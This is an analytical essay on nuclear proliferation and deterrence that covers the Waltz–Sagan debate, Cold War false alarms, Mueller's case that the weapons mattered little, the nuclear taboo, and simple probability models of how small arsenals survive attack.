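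Accounts differ on how far the false alarm went. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a report from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter. Brown said that staff had noticed oddities within a minute and dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. According to a headline on documents that the National Security Archive has since published, NORAD had concluded eight minutes in that an "Attack Was Underway".

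The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later described being woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. A minute before he meant to ring Carter, he learned from a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980, when another fault occurred. In the June fault, a failing 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with 2s, so that they reported 2 missiles and later 200. Bomber crews started their engines before staff established that the sensors had detected no missiles.

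On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly reported several missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, admires Petrov but doubts the common belief that he saved the world. Writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he points out that at least three further command centres would have assessed the alarm, and that Soviet leaders did not plan to launch on a warning alone. At most, they would have issued a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

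Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains why the Soviet Union could wait rather than launch on warning. Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, so planners relied on a secure second strike. According to one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedures have not changed.

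Historians disagree even more about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held that November. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, cite American intelligence reports that Soviet aircraft in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded. But Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, searched the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries and found that their observers had watched the exercise calmly. Both accounts could be right, since a commander can put some aircraft on alert without the leadership expecting war.

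The 1995 case looks the least dangerous. On 25 January a Russian radar crew detected a Norwegian-American rocket, launched to study the northern lights, and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the message never reached the crew. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the terminal for authorising a launch. One former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. Podvig rates the incident's seriousness three out of ten in the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), and suggests that someone may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

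B-59 seems the most worrying of these because a few exhausted men on the submarine had the weapon with them and nobody to ask. The false alarms all had to get past other sensors and several layers of command.

### Waltz's reply

Waltz replies that near misses show caution working. In each case somebody doubted the alarm, and people have good reason to doubt an alarm when acting on it could destroy their country. The older nuclear powers survived their crude early years, and *More Will Be Worse* quotes Waltz's point that relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China were at their worst in those years. Brown drew a similar lesson in 1979, when he told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could spread.

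Much of this is right. The Soviet habit of waiting for explosions was a deliberate precaution, as Waltz would have predicted. But it was luck that the signalling officer got stuck in the stairway. Brown also assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had removed any chance of a repeat, but within seven months NORAD had three more false alarms, at least two of them from a different fault. Its staff had learned something by then, since they launched no fighters. Sagan thinks such learning is usually slight, and notes that American commands repeated many of the risky practices of 1962 during a brief nuclear alert in 1973.

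A run of incidents that ended without nuclear use is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose there have been twelve serious incidents. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in nuclear use, all twelve would still end safely 54 per cent of the time. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, they would all end safely 99 per cent of the time. The record would not be very surprising in either case, although the risk per incident is 50 times higher in the first. The record therefore does little to show how dangerous the incidents were, which is why it matters whether Podvig is right about Petrov.

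### What eighty quiet years can tell us

The same problem arises with the record as a whole. If the chance of nuclear use in any one year is p, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 80 years, roughly the time since Nagasaki, the results are:

| Chance of nuclear use per year | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of at least one use in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
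| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3% | 9% | 91% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, and fairly strong evidence against 3 per cent. It is only weak evidence against 1 per cent, because at that rate there would be about a 45 per cent chance of 80 years without nuclear use. Even that risk would make nuclear use more likely than not within a lifetime.

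Someone in 1945 might have thought the annual chance of nuclear use was equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 3 per cent. After 80 years without nuclear use, that person should give those rates probabilities of about 63, 31 and 6 per cent. This is a big shift towards optimism, but it still leaves a 27 per cent chance of at least one use in the next 80 years.

These calculations assign every year the same risk, which is wrong. Much of the risk since 1945 probably fell in a few dangerous weeks, and the yearly figure averages those weeks with long stretches of calm.

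Sagan worries about the number of possessors because each one adds a risk of accidental use. Suppose each possessor has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of using a weapon by mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such event in 50 years is then 36 per cent with nine possessors and 59 per cent with eighteen. Waltz's argument requires the extra possessors to reduce the chance of deliberate nuclear use by at least as much as they increase the chance of accidental use.

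Survivorship bias is another reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the decades without nuclear use. Imagine a hundred worlds, each with a 3 per cent yearly risk of nuclear use. Only about nine would get through 80 years without it. If the wars in the other ninety-one left nobody alive to study history, every historian would be looking back on a peaceful record, however dangerous their world had been. How far we should discount the record for this reason is disputed, but the effect is strong only for wars that would leave almost no observers. A single accidental explosion, or a small nuclear exchange between two countries, would leave plenty of people to write about it, so the peaceful decades are some evidence about the risk of events of that size.

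### Would new possessors do worse?

Nearly all the near misses involved the American and Soviet arsenals. They show that nuclear weapons are dangerous to keep, but they don't by themselves show that more owners would add to the danger. Waltz asks why new nuclear states should have more trouble than the old ones did.

Sagan argues that poor states may build cruder weapons. United Nations inspectors who studied Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War found so much uranium in the core that one of them thought the bomb might go off if it fell off a desk. Sagan adds that states that build in secret can't easily test their safety features, and outsiders can't criticise them. He also notes that new rivals are often neighbours, which leaves them less warning of an attack. The superpowers began with hours of warning, because bombers are slow, and had decades of practice before submarines cut the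 time to less than ten minutes. India and Pakistan share a border and had very little warning from the start.

A leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack may also let junior commanders fire without asking. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's officers had orders to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. In January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition store near Basra, and the explosion was so big that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. Iraqi officers who saw a similar explosion near Baghdad might not have been able to check with anyone before deciding whether to fire.

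People inside the nuclear system are another source of risk. The American military screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons, and Sagan reports that each year it removed between 2.5 and 5 per cent of those it had previously approved. In 2001 neither India nor Pakistan had a comparable programme, though Pakistan has since introduced one. Insiders can also mislead their own government. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, intelligence officers told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. They may have misread a stray aircraft or made the story up to push him into testing.

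Theft is a related worry. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan complains that Waltz ignores the chance that terrorists will get a weapon as more states own them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the best-known figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, said in 1998 that the country had a "flawless" system for controlling its weapons, but in 2004 he confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries.

On unstable governments, Waltz asks whom the rivals in a civil war would aim a nuclear weapon at. Sagan is more concerned about what happens to the weapons during the fighting. Soldiers may fight around a storage site, or officers may move warheads in a hurry. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. He knew the risks, but he wanted a visible success to protect the weapons programme from political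 radicals.

The best counterargument is that new arsenals are small and simple. A few dozen warheads stored apart from their missiles are neither very complex nor tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory predicts fewer accidents. Sagan accepts this, and even recommends that the United States and Russia copy the arrangement. But he fears it won't last, because a state that worries about a surprise attack will want its weapons assembled and ready. India used to keep its warheads in storage and now has a dozen deployed. Waltz's second and third requirements conflict here, since the steps that make a force quicker to use, and perhaps harder to destroy, often make it easier to set off by mistake.

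### Deliberate risk-taking

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks Sagan concedes too much to Waltz. If bad management were the whole problem, Waltz would be right wherever organisations were run well. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, published in The National Interest, Trachtenberg argues that even safe, secure and perfectly managed nuclear forces would be dangerous, because governments would use the fear of war to get what they want.

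Waltz imagines an attacker who weighs the consequences and decides not to attack. Trachtenberg replies that wars often begin without anyone deciding to start one. In 1939 neither Hitler nor Britain wanted to fight the other, but each hoped the other would back down over Poland. It isn't clear which of them nuclear weapons would have deterred if both had owned them.

In a dispute between two nuclear states, each knows that the other is frightened and can try to exploit that fear. If one government accepts Waltz's argument and expects its rival to give way rather than risk nuclear war, it has a strong reason to make threats. If both governments expect this of each other, neither gives way. Thomas Schelling called such disputes contests in risk-taking, and the tactic is usually called brinkmanship. Before nuclear weapons, the weaker side could often see that it would lose, and gave in. When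 both sides have secure nuclear forces, military strength no longer shows who would win, so the advantage goes to whichever side seems more willing to risk nuclear war. Governments then have a reason to build a reputation for toughness, which makes it harder for them to back down in the next dispute.

Trachtenberg has some evidence that fear of nuclear war restrains leaders less than Waltz supposes. Kennedy's government accepted a confrontation over Cuba although it knew general war might follow. Trachtenberg thinks it would probably have invaded the island if the talks had failed, even though it believed some of the missiles there would be ready to fire. He also argues that Soviet policy became tougher after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but this example is less convincing because the communists won the Chinese civil war within weeks of the test, which gave Moscow another reason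 for confidence.

The Cold War became calmer after 1963, just as the United States lost its clear nuclear superiority. Waltz can claim this as a success for deterrence. Trachtenberg credits political understandings the two sides had reached by then, and thinks that without them a crisis over Berlin between equally armed rivals could have been very dangerous. The two explanations are hard to separate, since fear of nuclear war was presumably one reason both sides wanted an understanding. But if Trachtenberg is even partly right, new nuclear rivals who have settled nothing between them can't count on the calm the superpowers had after 1963.

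Brinkmanship also makes Sagan's accidents more dangerous. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand and never misses a real attack. In quiet times, an officer might put the chance of an attack on a given night at one in a million. An alarm then has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, and the officer can safely disbelieve it. In a crisis that both governments have pushed close to war, the officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a hundred. To that officer, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real.

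On 28 October 1962, the day after the confrontation over B-59, radar operators told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Someone had put a training tape into the live system. NORAD learned that the alarm was false only when no explosion followed.

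## The case that the weapons made little difference

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks nuclear weapons have mattered very little, whereas Waltz and Sagan both assume they matter a great deal. In *At All Costs* (Mueller, 2016), he sorts writers on proliferation into a large camp of alarmists, a tiny camp of "sanguinists" such as Waltz, and a nearly empty "irrelevantist" camp, to which he himself belongs.

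Mueller first made the argument in 1988, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*. He points out that anyone who says the bomb prevented a third world war has to believe there would have been one without it. He thinks the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of other reasons to avoid a war. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) says the weapons may have been sufficient to keep the peace but weren't necessary.

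### Peace without the bomb

Mueller first points to the memory of the Second World War, which killed some 50 million people. The world's leaders after 1945 had lived through it, and the Soviet leaders seemed obsessed with what their country had suffered. President Ford recalled that Leonid Brezhnev seized his hand at a meeting in 1974 and said he did not want to inflict that suffering on his people again.

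The two superpowers were also fairly content, since each dominated its own part of the world. The Soviet government wanted to spread communism, but its ideology favoured revolution, subversion and civil war over invasion, and Lenin had taught his followers to avoid risky ventures. Mueller adds that historians have found no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. He admits that fear of American bombs might be the reason, but thinks it much more likely that the idea never appealed to Soviet leaders.

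Lastly, both sides expected any fight between them to escalate. Governments started the two world wars hoping to avoid a long war of attrition. After 1945 a Soviet leader could not easily hope to avoid one, even if his army could reach the Atlantic, because the United States would have mobilised as it did after Pearl Harbor. Stalin knew how much the Americans could produce because they had sent him 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots during the war.

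Mueller attributes deterrence to the low value of the prize, whereas Waltz attributes it to the great damage retaliation would do. If the leader whose prize was worth 10 is content and values it at only 1, a 5 per cent chance of conventional retaliation, with a loss of 20, is enough to stop him, where it took 50 per cent before. At the extreme, no retaliation is needed. The United States could overrun Canada but doesn't, because it has nothing to gain.

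Mueller calls this general stability, meaning that both sides much prefer peace even to a war they would win. He thinks strategists worry far too much about crisis stability. By 1988 accurate missiles with several warheads had probably made a first strike more tempting, yet the superpowers had not had a really dangerous confrontation for 25 years. He thinks shifts in the nuclear balance matter about as little as gaining or losing $1,000 does to a millionaire.

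The end of the Cold War fits this argument well. The rivalry collapsed in 1989 because Soviet leaders gave up their revolutionary aims, even though both arsenals were still enormous.

### How much worse is nuclear war?

Mueller says that jumping from a fiftieth-floor window is more frightening than jumping from a fifth-floor one, but anyone who values their life will do neither. Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply published alongside the 1988 article, thinks the comparison leaves out too much. The Second World War destroyed the governments that started it, but most Germans and Japanese survived and their children did well. The victors survived too, and the Soviet Union emerged much more powerful. A leader could look at that war and hope to be on the winning side of the next one, but nobody could sensibly hope for that after an all-out nuclear exchange.

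Conventional war also does its damage slowly, so a government can start one expecting to make peace before the losses become unbearable. Sometimes the attacker wins quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel did in 1967. Jervis accepts that war would be unlikely if everyone were certain a new one would last for years. But he thinks that without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept looking for a way to win in weeks and might eventually have believed it had found one.

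*Nuclear Myth-Busting*, a criticism of Ward Wilson's similar scepticism about the bomb, also stresses that nuclear weapons could destroy a state in minutes. But it also notes that Iraqi air and missile attacks on Iranian cities, though modest by the standards of the 1940s, helped persuade Iran to accept a ceasefire in 1988. That supports Mueller, because it suggests that modern governments can find even limited conventional bombing hard to bear.

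Even if several things kept the peace, removing one could still have made war more likely. Suppose the superpowers went through twenty serious crises, and fear of another conventional world war alone would have prevented war in 99 crises out of 100. The chance of getting through all twenty without war would be 82 per cent, so Mueller would be right that peace was the likely result. If fear of nuclear war independently prevented 99 out of every 100 remaining wars, the chance would rise to 99.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the two fears are surely not independent, since a leader reckless enough to ignore one may well ignore the other. But the example shows that nuclear weapons could have prevented a great many deaths on average even if peace was likely without them.

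Mueller largely concedes this when he calls the weapons "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". Whether they are worth having then depends on their drawbacks, including the risk of accidents that Sagan describes.

### 1939 and 1962

The obvious objection is that the memory of the First World War did not stop Europe from going to war in 1939. Mueller replies that nearly everyone had learned to avoid another such war. He thinks the Second World War would probably never have happened if Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had been the only countries able to start it. Germans at every level were very reluctant to fight, and Hitler told his generals that he alone had the nerve for what he planned. Mussolini had to deceive his generals to get even a small war. Japan, which the First World War had barely touched, was the only country where many people were willing to risk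 a big war.

This is a reasonable account of 1939, but it makes peace depend heavily on who is in charge. If Hitler could drag a reluctant country into war, the peace after 1945 required that nobody like him take power in Washington or Moscow. Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons would be useful against such a person, and in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018) he still wanted the United States to keep enough of them for that purpose.

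Jervis agrees that Hitler was exceptional and that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied. But he doubts that satisfaction is enough to keep the peace, because states that want only to keep what they have can still frighten each other into war when one side's defences look like a threat to the other.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also poses a problem for Mueller's argument. Few governments have emphasised the memory of the Second World War more than Russia's, yet it began the largest European war since 1945, apparently expecting to win quickly. Ukraine is not a great power, so the invasion doesn't refute his claim about war between great powers. But it supports Jervis's point that the memory of a long war may not restrain a leader who expects a quick victory.

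Critics also point out that leaders in crises talked about nuclear war and were plainly afraid of it. During the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy heard that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, he said, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." Jervis interprets the remark as fear that a small mistake could lead to total destruction.

Mueller answers that Khrushchev and Kennedy both kept thinking about earlier wars during the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he had been through two world wars and had seen war sweep through cities and villages. Kennedy had been reading Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* and did not want to blunder into war as Europe's governments had in 1914. Mueller concludes that the two leaders would have been about as cautious if they had known that any fighting would stay conventional.

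The quotations don't support a conclusion that strong. Kennedy's lesson from 1914 was about how wars start, so it is little evidence of which kind of war he was afraid of starting. Khrushchev had experienced only conventional war, so he would naturally have described that kind even if he feared nuclear war. Mueller also cites a war game that Thomas Schelling ran for the Pentagon in 1961, in which senior officials refused to start a war however outrageous the provocation. But the players knew that both sides had nuclear weapons, so the game can't show what they would have done without them.

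### Why the spread of the weapons would change little

Mueller thinks governments have been wrong about proliferation in much the same way. In the early 1960s Kennedy expected China to dominate South-East Asia as soon as it had a bomb. John McCone, the head of the CIA, warned that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" unless the Western alliance grew much stronger. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, argued in reports that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia and that China would avoid rash military action. Mueller is right that events went largely as Johnson predicted, apart from the border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969.

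Mueller also does not think a new possessor can use the weapons to push its neighbours around. The United States could not do so even when it was the only country with the bomb. Threatened states would band together, as they did after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. Some people fear that a madman will get the bomb, but Mueller replies that two already have, Stalin and Mao. Stalin was planning to change the Soviet climate by planting trees when he acquired it, and Mao had just presided over a famine that killed tens of millions.

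He also lists occasions when the weapons failed to deter. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. These cases weaken Waltz's argument less than Mueller supposes, because Waltz never thought Israel's bombs could protect the land it had occupied, which is where the Arab armies attacked. Ukraine's attack on Russia's nuclear bomber bases in June 2025, using drones smuggled into the country in cargo trucks, is harder for Waltz to explain. According to Ukrainian assessments reported in Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, the drones destroyed at least ten aircraft and damaged 41 in all.

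Hudson Institute's *Why Worry*, a review of *Atomic Obsession*, questions whether so many leaders could have been deluded for 65 years into paying for useless weapons. Mueller's best answer is that most leaders weren't deluded. Canada worked on atomic research with Britain and the United States during the Second World War and could have built a bomb afterwards, but never seriously considered it. Dozens of countries have since done the same, and Mueller thinks they saw that the weapons were dangerous, expensive and likely to upset their neighbours.

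Mueller is less convincing on accidents. He expects new possessors to store their few bombs in pieces, as South Africa did, and he cites the historian Evan Luard, who studied the wars since 1400 and found none that began by accident. But for most of that time no government had to decide within minutes whether it was under attack. Mueller also argues that since none of the predicted disasters has happened, either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks were overstated. But we could have avoided a serious risk with only ordinary luck, since even a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster would leave about a 45 per cent chance of 80 years without one.

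Mueller argues that the real harm comes from trying to stop proliferation. The American government justified the Iraq war largely by the need to keep such weapons from Saddam Hussein. The war led to more than 100,000 deaths, which by Mueller's count is more than the bombs killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. In 1994 the United States moved towards war with North Korea over its nuclear programme, though the Pentagon estimated that a full-scale war could kill a million people.

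The deaths caused by a preventive war should be compared with the deaths it avoids, rather than with the toll at Hiroshima. If one more possessor raised the annual chance of a war killing 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. Over ten years that would be 100,000, which matches the lower estimates for Iraq. Mueller's example still counts against the Iraq war, because Saddam had shelved his weapons programmes years before and the invasion prevented nothing.

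### Trade, democracy, borders and alliances

Other scholars explain the peace without reference to nuclear weapons. Richard Rosecrance, in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986), argued that countries can now grow rich more easily by trade than by conquest. Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that liberal democracies hardly ever fight one another.

Mueller's preferred explanation is that countries have lost their taste for war, as people once did for duelling. He calls this "Hollandization", after the Dutch, who gave up competing as a great power in 1713. Sweden followed in 1721, and France and Germany gave up their great-power rivalry with each other after 1945. By his count in 1988, the 48 richest countries had fought no wars among themselves since 1945, apart from the Falklands and the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Nuclear weapons can hardly explain the peace between some of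 these countries, such as Spain and Italy.

A fourth explanation is the norm against conquest. The United Nations Charter forbids states to take territory by force, and a large coalition reversed Iraq's seizure of Kuwait. Sceptics doubt that such rules restrain anyone. An essay from the 1980s in The New York Review of Books points out that sixty-two nations signed a pact outlawing war in 1928 and then forgot it. The Jakarta Post's *Nuclear deterrence is no longer enough* (2026) credits nuclear weapons with ending wars of conquest between great powers, and says Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine damaged the order built after 1945.

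American alliances may have mattered more than any of these in Europe and East Asia. They protected West Germany and Japan, so their neighbours did not have to watch either country rearm on its own. Since the protection included a promise to use nuclear weapons, this explanation isn't fully separate from the nuclear one. Mueller thinks the alliances came from memories of Hitler rather than from nuclear strategy. He points out that small members, such as France and Romania, loosened their ties. If nuclear strategy had shaped the alliances, he argues, small allies would have tried to keep those ties, and the superpowers would have been wary of allies who could drag them into war.

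Statisticians dispute whether the long peace is unusual enough to need any of these explanations. If it is, the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is hard to explain by commerce or shared democracy, because they traded little and only one was a democracy. Mueller's reasons and fear of the bomb both apply to them, which is why he and Jervis argue about that pair. Heavy trade between the United States and China today doesn't guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany also traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

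### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, asks a narrower question in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She wants to know why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, whether or not there was a war on. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't be the whole answer, because the United States had no nuclear rival until 1949 and later fought North Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which had the bomb. (In Vietnam it did have to consider how Moscow and Beijing might respond.)

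Tannenwald argues that a moral rule against first use of the weapons developed over time. Protest movements and governments without the bomb promoted it, and leaders gradually stopped thinking of the weapons as usable. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained that people were putting atomic weapons in a special category, and he wanted to end the distinction. He evidently felt no great revulsion himself, but he had to take other people's into account. When the United States hinted during the 1991 Gulf War that it might answer Iraqi chemical weapons with nuclear ones, Mueller notes that the threat was pure bluff.

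The norm against using nuclear weapons is hard to separate from self-interest, because a leader who holds back because the world would be appalled is both obeying the norm and serving his own interests. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, no nuclear power had used the weapons because none had found it worthwhile. Mueller says there are few targets that conventional weapons can't attack just as well.

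People also disagree about how strong the taboo still is. Taipei Times (2022) reported a sense that it was weakening as memories faded and smaller weapons made nuclear use seem more conceivable, while *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025) takes the opposite view. Russia has threatened nuclear use over Ukraine, but Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, still counted the weapons' non-use as a success of the Western response.

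The taboo fits badly with Waltz's argument. A weak state's bomb protects it from invasion only if the invader thinks the weak state might fire first, and a stronger taboo makes that seem less likely. Tannenwald is also more worried about the weapons than Mueller is. In a reply to his 2018 article, she pointed to the near misses and compared relying on the weapons to Russian roulette.

### If many more states had the weapons

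The explanations lead to different expectations about a world with many more possessors.

| What has restrained states | What to expect if the weapons spread widely |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation (Waltz) | Fewer wars between possessors, provided the spread is gradual |
| Memory, contentment and the cost of any big war (Mueller) | Little change, so long as the new possessors are content |
| Trade | Little change, unless sanctions on new possessors cut the trade |
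| Democracy | Peace among democratic possessors, with no promise about the rest |
| Norm against conquest | More strain, if possessors use the weapons to shield land they have seized |
| American alliances | More danger, if allies build bombs because they no longer trust Washington |
| Nuclear taboo | No nuclear use while every new possessor accepts the rule, though wars may continue |

Mueller doesn't expect to see such a world, because he thinks few governments will want the weapons. But if twenty governments changed their minds within a decade, they would probably be acting out of fear or ambition, and his explanation of peace depends on states being neither frightened nor ambitious. Jervis warned in 1988 that strongly dissatisfied countries would not necessarily repeat the superpowers' stable relationship if they got the bomb. Even on Mueller's view, a rapid spread would therefore be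 bad news, because it would be a sign that states were becoming less content.

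## Whether new possessors can secure their weapons before being attacked

If twenty governments set out to build nuclear bombs within a decade, each would go through some dangerous years, first with a programme but no weapons, and then with a few weapons that an enemy might hope to destroy. Waltz expects states to get through these years fairly easily, but Sagan doesn't.

### How many launchers are enough

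Suppose an attack destroys each of n launchers with probability k, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys them all is kⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − kⁿ.

| Launchers | Chance one survives, k = 0.9 | k = 0.95 | k = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 39% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 87% |

A larger force is much safer, but better enemy intelligence can cancel the gain. If k, the chance that an attack destroys any given launcher, rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a state needs about 105 launchers to be as safe as it was with ten.

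An attacker can also raise k by firing several missiles at each launcher. If one missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a launcher whose position the attacker knows, four have a 94 per cent chance and seven a 99 per cent chance. Using seven missiles on each of ten launchers takes seventy warheads. Russia or the United States could easily spare that many, but it would be more than a third of India's stockpile. Whether a force can survive an attack therefore depends partly on the size of the attacker's stockpile.

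Concealment and mobility help protect weapons because an attacker has to know where to aim. A truck-mounted missile launcher that has driven for half an hour at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its garage. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, an attacker who has not located the truck since it left would need about a hundred warheads to cover that area. In practice trucks keep to roads, so the attacker could use fewer.

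By Waltz's reasoning, even the worst figure in the table is enough to deter an attack. The leader who stood to win 10 and lose 1,000 gave up at a 1 per cent chance of retaliation, and the chance with ten badly exposed launchers is 9.6 per cent. But a leader who thinks war is coming anyway will compare striking first with waiting for the enemy to strike. If k is 0.99 and the harm is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, striking first cuts the expected harm to a hundredth, so it would look sensible to a leader who put the chance of an enemy attack at just over 1 per cent. Against a thousand warheads, the same rate of success would still leave ten, enough to ruin most countries. A small force may therefore be enough to deter an enemy in quiet times, yet give it a reason to strike first in a crisis.

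### Launchers that fail together

The formula assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is often untrue of real forces. Launchers share bases, roads, radio links and operating routines, so an attacker who learns one secret may learn where all of them are. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a spy has given the enemy the entire hiding plan, which would let it destroy every launcher. The chance that any survive then cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many the state builds. If all fifty launchers are in one tunnel complex that an attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying, the chance that any survive is 10 per cent, the same as for a single launcher there.

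Submarines are the hardest launchers to find, but a small navy has few of them at sea. Britain and France each have four missile submarines so that at least one is always on patrol. All the missiles on a submarine survive or sink with it, so an attacker striking by surprise may have to destroy only one submarine at sea, though its chance of doing so is very low.

Every launcher also depends on somebody giving the order to fire. The American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in its opening strikes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran had no nuclear weapons. If it had possessed them and only Khamenei could order their use, its surviving launchers would have been useless until somebody took over his authority.

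### Wohlstetter's hurdles

A retaliatory force must do more than survive an attack, but even survival can be unlikely for a small force. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the common belief that a few bombs are enough to deter anyone. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter put the chance of a bomber surviving such an attack at about one in a million, even if the Americans kept the ten bombers at separate sites in extremely strong shelters.

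He listed six hurdles. A force must:

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. get past the enemy's defences;
6. destroy its target despite any shelters.

Suppose each of ten launchers has a 10 per cent chance of surviving and then an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last four hurdles, all independently. The chance that at least one launcher survives is 65 per cent, but the chance that at least one survives and clears all four hurdles is 34 per cent.

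Measures that help with one hurdle can make another harder. Submarines are hard to destroy, but an enemy may jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that would send the order to fire. Small missiles are easy to hide but carry fewer decoys to confuse the defences. Spreading bombers over more bases costs money, and Wohlstetter estimated that one missile costing $16 million could destroy a squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he thought the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

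His warning about American bases near the Soviet Union applies well to new possessors. He estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as it could across an ocean, with more than twice the accuracy and much less warning. A state whose main enemy is a neighbour may have to keep its whole arsenal similarly close to that enemy.

Waltz would answer that the attacker faces all these uncertainties too. Wohlstetter had already replied that people confuse the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. If the Americans don't know how accurate Soviet missiles are, their ignorance does not deter the Soviet Union. The attacker can study the defender's weaknesses for years and choose when to strike. But Wohlstetter gives too little weight to the fact that an attacker can never rehearse the actual attack. He also expected American deterrence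 to be in real danger at times during the 1960s, but the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles when the decade began, and the Americans had protected their force by the time it had many.

Wohlstetter's account of what might tempt an attacker has held up better. He thought Soviet leaders might choose a surprise attack if the alternatives looked worse, such as a disastrous defeat in a smaller war or a revolt spreading through their satellites. He also pointed out that Russia had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War, so its leaders might risk a war in which they expected fewer deaths.

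### The price of certain retaliation

A state with a small force can make retaliation more certain by letting junior commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, but it faces what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order an attack and never to go off otherwise, and most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve.

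Suppose a government lets ten missile crews launch on their own, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of doing so when it shouldn't. The chance of at least one unauthorised launch in twenty years is 18 per cent. Delegation might also raise the chance of retaliation after a surprise attack from 60 to 95 per cent. But the government runs the risk of a mistake every year, while the higher chance of retaliation protects it only by making an attack less likely. By Waltz's arithmetic, 60 per cent was already far more than it needed to deter an attack.

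A government could wait until a crisis to delegate authority, but crews are most likely to believe a false alarm then. It could also rely on bombers. Wohlstetter noted that the American air force could send bombers towards their targets with orders to turn back unless they received a second instruction, whereas nobody could reliably recall a missile. This option is less useful to a state whose airfields the enemy's missiles can reach within minutes.

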